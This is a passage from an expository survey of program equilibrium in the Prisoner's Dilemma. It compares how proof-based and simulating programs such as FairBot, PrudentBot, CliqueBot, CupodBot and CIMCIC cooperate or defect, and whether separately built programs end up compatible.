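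Evans and Thomas also found a strategy that does guarantee efficiency, by threatening the counterpart instead of reassuring it. The strategy cooperates until the counterpart fails to cooperate in some round t. It then punishes the counterpart for just enough rounds to push its average payoff below 1/t, whatever it earned before, and cooperates again. If the counterpart's highest possible payoff is 3, a failure in round 10 leads to 291 rounds of punishment, and a failure in round 100 leads to 29,901 (own calculation).

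A counterpart that keeps failing to cooperate gets an average payoff of zero, so even a tiny chance that cooperation will work is worth taking. Nobody has to be convinced that the strategy is friendly, and it is enough for one player's distribution to include it. The proof requires that randomising does not help a player to punish, and that players don't discount the future. Evans and Thomas leave open whether a similar result holds when both players discount equally.

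### Where the proof fails for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a common interest game, because a player who defects on a cooperator earns 5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Anderlini's revealing program can still show its counterpart that it will cooperate. But the counterpart's best reply to a cooperator is to defect, so the revealing program earns 0 instead of the best payoff it would earn in a common interest game.

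A better signal would not help, because defecting is still the better choice whatever the sender does. Both equilibrium programs therefore defect after every message, and each gets a payoff of 1 in every equilibrium (own calculation).

Anderlini contrasts this with the work of McAfee and Howard, where mutual cooperation is possible because programs receive each other's true code.

The theorem applies to a restricted version of the problem. When two unexploitable programs meet, they either both cooperate or both defect. If designers choose only among DefectBot, CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, each pairing gives both designers 3 or both 1, so they are playing a common interest game. If the designers exchange one round of messages before choosing, and setting aside penalties for not halting, each would receive 3 in every equilibrium for ε below 1/2 (own calculation). But this restriction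 excludes CooperateBot, which removes the temptation to exploit.

Even without messages, the toy weights can select cooperation if programs can read each other's code. Suppose each designer can submit any of the five programs in the toy code, and expects to face the other's equilibrium program with probability 1 − ε and a program drawn from the toy weights with probability ε. PrudentBot is the best reply to every program except second-order CooperateBot, to which FairBot is the best reply when ε is small. Second-order CooperateBot is never a best reply, so for any ε above zero the only equilibrium is a pair of PrudentBots (own calculation).

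That result changes if we add the 8-bit program that cooperates only if it proves that its counterpart defects. DefectBot scores 5 against this program and PrudentBot scores 1. The program has a weight of 16, so the difference adds 64 to DefectBot's side, which more than cancels PrudentBot's lead of 34. A pair of DefectBots is then an equilibrium too. Adding CupodBot, which is also 8 bits long, restores PrudentBot's lead (own calculation).

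### Making costly mistakes rarer

In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, a forum post described as work in progress, Kosoy (2015) points out that a suitably chosen distribution of small errors can stabilise a bad equilibrium. To exclude arbitrary distributions, Kosoy proposes that the payoffs determine how likely each error is.

Each player submits a program exactly t bits long, which reads the other's code and runs for at most t steps. A player chooses each program with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the program's expected payoff and T is the temperature. At a high temperature, all programs are almost equally likely. As the temperature falls, programs with payoffs far below the best become rare much faster than programs with payoffs slightly below it. Kosoy keeps only the equilibria that players approach as T goes to zero.

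Kosoy believes this eliminates a pair of DefectBots. A player who replaces DefectBot with a conditional cooperator loses nothing against another DefectBot, and does better against any program that cooperates with the replacement.

However, the rule also keeps some bad equilibria. One example is a CliqueBot that cooperates with its copies only 10% of the time. Two of these earn 1.29 each, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 1 (own calculation).

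In Kosoy's remedy, players choose how to react to each other's moves instead of choosing programs. A reaction may be random, and there must be at least one move that it has some chance of making whatever the other player does. The players then react to each other repeatedly, and each player's payoff is the long-run average. Kosoy believes that only one kind of reaction survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It always cooperates in response to cooperation, and the probability that it cooperates in response to defection shrinks towards zero. Both players then cooperate.

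Kosoy states this as a belief, without proof. In a comment, Kosoy adds that it holds only if mutual cooperation is worth at least the average of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs. The payoffs used here meet this condition, since mutual cooperation is worth 3 and the average is 2.5.

Every program in the proposal has the same length, so length plays no explicit role. But a short program that ignores the bits after its end can be padded to that length in many ways, and the number of ways doubles for each bit the program is shorter. At a very high temperature, Kosoy's distribution over what programs do is therefore close to a simplicity prior (own calculation).

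DefectBot's advantage from its shorter text disappears at zero temperature. Suppose the only choices are DefectBot and a CliqueBot that takes 10 more bits and ignores padding, so that there are 1,024 DefectBots for every CliqueBot. If the counterpart is a CliqueBot with probability q, submitting CliqueBot earns 2q more than submitting DefectBot. The odds of a player choosing CliqueBot are then e^(2q/T) / 1024. At a temperature of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose DefectBot about 99.9% of the time. Below a temperature of about 0.005, that equilibrium no longer exists, and both players almost always choose CliqueBot (own calculation).

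## Whether separately built agents choose compatible programs

Arguments like Anderlini's and Kosoy's concern pairs of compatible programs. Two builders working separately have to arrive at such a pair without seeing each other's programs. Reasoning from simplicity could lead both to the same program, or to different programs that still cooperate.

### Arriving at the same text

Suppose each builder decides to submit the shortest program that cooperates with its own copy. That program is CooperateBot, so the builders also require that no counterpart can exploit the program. CliqueBot and FairBot both qualify. CliqueBot is probably shorter on a reference machine with a brief command for comparing texts, and FairBot may be shorter on one with a brief command for searching for proofs. If CliqueBot is shorter on one builder's machine and FairBot is shorter on the other's, each builder earns 1.

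Two builders who both choose CliqueBot can still fail to cooperate, because CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If they write identical code with probability s, each expects to earn 3s + (1 − s), or 1 + 2s. With s = 0.1, each expects 1.2, barely more than the 1 that DefectBot would earn from the same counterpart. With s = 0.9, each expects 2.8. If the builders choose independently among ten equally attractive texts, s is 0.1. For s to reach 0.9, each must choose one particular text about 95% of the time (own calculation).

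Simplicity alone does not produce that much agreement. Oesterheld's two versions of CliqueBot, one testing whether the texts are equal and the other whether they differ, have nearly the same length, while a change of reference machine can shift lengths by hundreds of bits. Two builders could therefore each submit the version that is shortest on their own machine and still submit different texts. Knowing each other's machines would not solve this, because if each submitted the version that is shorter on the other's machine, they would swap texts and their programs would still defect. Even a shared machine leaves ties, since "if mine equals yours" is as long as "if yours equals mine", so the builders would also need a tie-breaking rule such as alphabetical order. Every matching pair of texts is an equilibrium with the same payoffs, so the builders can't use the payoffs to choose one.

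A builder can avoid the problem by submitting a program that examines behaviour, such as FairBot. Suppose the other builder submits such a program with probability r, and otherwise submits a CliqueBot that matches the first builder's with probability s. FairBot earns 1 + 2r and CliqueBot earns 1 + 2(1 − r)s, so FairBot earns more if r exceeds s/(1 + s). This threshold is about 9% when s is 0.1 and 47% when s is 0.9 (own calculation).

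### Simulating and proving

Some programs that examine behaviour, such as FairBot, search for a proof. The simulating program described earlier, which Oesterheld calls the ε-grounded FairBot, instead cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies its counterpart's move. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, they run (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, a number that grows as ε shrinks and reaches 99 when ε is 0.01 (own calculation). Filan found this wasteful, because the proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't get longer in this way. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of simulations at random without running them.

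A smaller ε makes the programs run longer on average, but a large one can make exploitation profitable. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium as long as ε is at most 2/3. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 5 instead of 4, the limit falls to 1/3. At ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates five times out of six then earns about 3.02 from an ε-grounded FairBot, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating (own calculation). The two builders don't have to choose the same ε, and their programs will halt and cooperate if at least one of them chooses a value above zero.

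In the same note, Oesterheld proves that the simulating and proving designs cooperate with each other. The argument for FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot has three steps:

1. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. Peano Arithmetic can prove this.
2. If Peano Arithmetic proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
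3. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that if the ε-grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, it happens. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is provable, so FairBot finds the proof and both programs cooperate.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes another proof-based program, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, CIMCIC needs to prove only this implication, so the two cooperate without relying on Löb's theorem.

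PrudentBot requires proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept a counterpart that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If one builder picks θ = 0.95 and the other picks ε = 0.1, PrudentBot defects and earns 1.4 on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.9 (own calculation). The builders don't have to write identical programs, but they must choose compatible values of θ and ε.

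With that adjustment, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. None of them achieves mutual cooperation with CliqueBot. For simplicity, Oesterheld ignores limits on proof length.

### How many FairBots there are

Builders who write FairBot in their own way often end up with the same rule. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum post, points out that the definition used by Barasz and colleagues, the one in cousin_it's earlier post, and a condition proposed by James Payor are logically equivalent. CIMCIC is also equivalent to these when proof searches are unlimited (own calculation). If CIMCIC cooperates, Peano Arithmetic can prove that it does. Combined with the implication CIMCIC found, that its own cooperation implies its counterpart's, this proves that the counterpart cooperates, which is what FairBot looks for. Conversely, a proof that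 the counterpart cooperates becomes a proof of CIMCIC's implication with one trivial step added.

The post's author suspects that, among programs that look only at how the counterpart treats them, FairBot is the only unexploitable one that cooperates with itself. The conjecture doesn't cover PrudentBot, which also checks how the counterpart treats DefectBot. A commenter who worked on the problem with the language model Claude found that the conjecture holds for the simplest such programs but fails for more complicated ones.

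The simplest programs can search for a proof that the counterpart cooperates and a proof that it defects. They may find neither, only the first, only the second, or both, and they can find both only if Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. An unexploitable program must defect when it finds neither proof or only a proof of defection. It can make either move in the other two cases, which gives four possible rules. The commenter's result is that only one of these, FairBot, cooperates with itself.

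This is the best support for the idea that simplicity leads builders to the same behaviour. They may disagree about how to write the rule and how many bits it takes, but the shortest kind of rule that meets both requirements allows only one behaviour.

The commenter's counterexample to the full conjecture, which I'll call the two-step FairBot, cooperates if it proves that there is a proof that its counterpart cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. It also cooperates with FairBot, by Löb's theorem (own calculation). But PrudentBot defects against it, because PrudentBot can't prove that the two-step FairBot defects against DefectBot. To prove this, the stronger system PrudentBot uses for the test would have to prove its own consistency. Since PrudentBot defects, the two-step FairBot can't prove that there is a proof of PrudentBot's cooperation, so it defects too and both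 builders earn 1. A reply to the comment adds that PrudentBot's stronger system can't prove that the two-step FairBot is unexploitable. A builder who wants to cooperate with PrudentBot needs a program that PrudentBot can prove defects against DefectBot.

### A friendlier default that does worse

A builder might also try a more generous program than FairBot. CupodBot, FairBot's mirror image, cooperates unless it proves that its counterpart defects, so it never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues nevertheless prove that two CupodBots defect against each other when their proof limits are large, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. Löb's theorem guarantees that each program finds the proof it searches for, and CupodBot searches for a proof of defection. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the names of the moves don't matter. If a program makes move A whenever it proves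 that its counterpart makes move A, two copies will both make move A, even if A is defection.

People usually guess wrong about these pairings. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what FairBot does against itself, and about 95% expected both programs to defect after the proof search ran out.

The outcome of FairBot against CupodBot was harder to prove. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it by symmetry, because swapping the two moves in the programs does not swap them inside the procedure that checks proofs. Duclaux and colleagues used the argument described earlier to confirm the conjecture for their own proof system, at every shared proof limit. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000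 lines, but a reader who accepts Lean and the library it draws on has to trust only ten definitions.

The outcome of CIMCIC against CupodBot is not fully settled. If CIMCIC can prove in time that its cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it can't, but CupodBot can prove in time that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither can find its proof in time, CIMCIC exploits CupodBot. Showing that either proof can be found in time would resolve the open problem about proof lengths that also leaves PrudentBot's results uncertain.

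The table lists what happens when the main designs meet.

| Pair | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot and CliqueBot | Both cooperate | Identical texts |
| CliqueBot and FairBot, CIMCIC or PrudentBot | Both defect | None |
| FairBot and FairBot or CIMCIC | Both cooperate | Large proof limits |
| ε-grounded FairBot and FairBot or CIMCIC | Both cooperate | Unlimited proof search, ε above 0 |
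| ε-grounded FairBot and PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Unlimited proof search, θ at most 1 − ε |
| PrudentBot and FairBot, CIMCIC or PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Unlimited proof search (uncertain with a shared limit) |
| Two-step FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Unlimited proof search (own calculation) |
| Two-step FairBot and PrudentBot | Both defect | Unlimited proof search |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect | Large proof limits |
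| FairBot and CupodBot | FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | Any shared proof limit |
| CIMCIC and CupodBot | Unsettled | Depends on two open questions about proof length |

### Populations of mixed designs

Programs of different designs can coexist in a fully cooperative population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. The eight were CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate their counterparts, including second-order CooperateBot. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, FairBot and second-order CooperateBot survived together. FairBot made up at least 15% of the final population in every run. The simulations did not include PrudentBot, which would have exploited the surviving CooperateBots.

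If everyone submits the same text, a program can single out that text and defect only against it. Duclaux and colleagues added two such programs, one that cooperates with everything except the exact text of FairBot and one that cooperates with everything except the exact text of CupodBot. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. It returned to 100% when they also added CIMCIC and its mirror image. CIMCIC follows nearly the same rule as FairBot, but its text is different, so the program that targets FairBot cooperates with it.

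These populations started from random mixtures rather than a simplicity prior. If the population instead starts with only CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, in the toy code's shares, and each program's share grows according to its payoff, FairBot's share first falls from about 1.5% to about 1% while the DefectBots exploit the CooperateBots. Once the CooperateBots are nearly gone, FairBots earn more than DefectBots because they cooperate with one another, and they eventually take over (own calculation). This recovery takes time, so it doesn't help a program submitted once to a single game.

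### Programs that receive a belief instead of code

Outside formal games, a program rarely gets to read its counterpart's complete code. Filan suggested that the proofs in this work stand in for good beliefs that may not be proofs, and he hoped that something like Löb's theorem would still hold for them. Duclaux and colleagues model a related situation in which each program receives a probability distribution over possible counterparts. The distribution depends on the program the other player submitted but may not identify it.

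An adapted version of FairBot goes through the counterparts that its belief allows and searches for a proof that each would cooperate if that counterpart knew for certain whom it faced. It cooperates if the counterparts for which it finds a proof have a total probability of at least α. This version can be exploited, because the real counterpart may not be one of the programs that the belief favours.

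A simplicity prior can help a builder choose a program, but the program itself needs information about the particular counterpart (own inference). Suppose players in the model can always replace their program with one that makes a different move, without changing what the other program receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which each player submits one fixed program then have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game without code, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players whose programs received only the simplicity prior would be in this position, since each program would receive the same distribution whatever it met.

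How much information full cooperation needs depends on α. Duclaux and colleagues tested two kinds of belief with the same eight programs. One spreads probability over programs that behave like the true counterpart, and the other over programs whose code resembles it. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the belief removes. The table gives the lowest transparency at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

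| Required probability α | Belief based on behaviour | Belief based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds, and none did below them. When programs were less cautious, similar code was enough for cooperation at lower transparency, but similar behaviour was the better guide at α = 0.8 and 0.9. The thresholds assume the less favourable answer to the open problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but each α no longer has a single threshold.

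All the programs in each simulation used the same α, but separate builders might choose different values. Suppose two programs receive a belief that gives 70% probability to counterparts they would cooperate with. A program with α = 0.6 cooperates and one with α = 0.8 defects, so the first builder earns 0 and the second earns 5 (own calculation). The first, less cautious builder would have earned 1 if both programs had defected, as two mismatched CliqueBots do.

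### What the builders still have to match

Proof-based programs can cooperate without having identical texts, and the theorems of Critch and colleagues don't even require the two programs to be in the same programming language. But several design choices in such a program can still prevent cooperation.

The length limit on proofs can affect whether two programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a CupodBot that searches only for proofs of up to 10 characters. It cooperates with DefectBot because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. A FairBot whose limit is too small defects against another FairBot, which then defects too, however large its own limit, because there is no cooperation to prove (own calculation). A builder who penalizes running time is more likely to choose a small limit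 than one who weights programs by their length alone.

Two PrudentBots may defect against each other whatever limits their builders choose. If the open problem about proof lengths has the unfavourable answer, each needs a larger limit than the other to cooperate, which is impossible (own calculation).

Compatibility also depends on the strength of each program's proof system. Filan noted that if one program uses too strong a system, the other has trouble proving things about it. PrudentBot has similar trouble with the two-step FairBot.

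Builders may also need to agree on the order in which their programs search for proofs. Trying every text in turn as a possible proof is very slow, but according to Critch and colleagues, two FairBots that try the proof of their mutual cooperation first finish in a tiny fraction of a second. That proof depends on details of how the builders wrote their programs, so programs that use this shortcut can differ less. In 2022, Critch and colleagues left open whether two FairBots with a better search could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, and how different the two programs could be. They expected that cooperation would be possible.

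If programs cooperate only with some probability, their builders must also choose compatible probabilities. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it proves that the counterpart cooperates with probability at least q. When two of these with q = 0.9 meet, both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent. But if one builder chooses 0.9 and the other 0.95, the stricter program can never prove that its counterpart cooperates often enough, so it defects, and then the other does too. A builder can prevent this by requiring a lower probability of cooperation than the program itself offers, for example by cooperating 95% of the time with any program that provably cooperates at least 80% of the time (own calculation).

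Even without a simplicity prior, a builder who expects to meet FairBots has a reason to write a short program with few conditions. FairBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify, and Critch and colleagues point out that it does not reward cooperative programs whose code is too tangled to analyse.

Differences in how builders treat CooperateBot are harder to reconcile, because they make PrudentBot and second-order CooperateBot defect against each other. When proof searches are unlimited, FairBot cooperates with both, but it earns less than PrudentBot from CooperateBots. Suppose a fraction a of counterparts are FairBots from other builders, and the rest follow the toy weights. With unlimited searches, PrudentBot cooperates with those FairBots and still earns more than FairBot whenever a is below 1. If the open problem about proof lengths has the unfavourable answer and all programs share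 one limit, PrudentBot earns only 1 from each FairBot, and FairBot is the better submission once a exceeds about 32% (own calculation).
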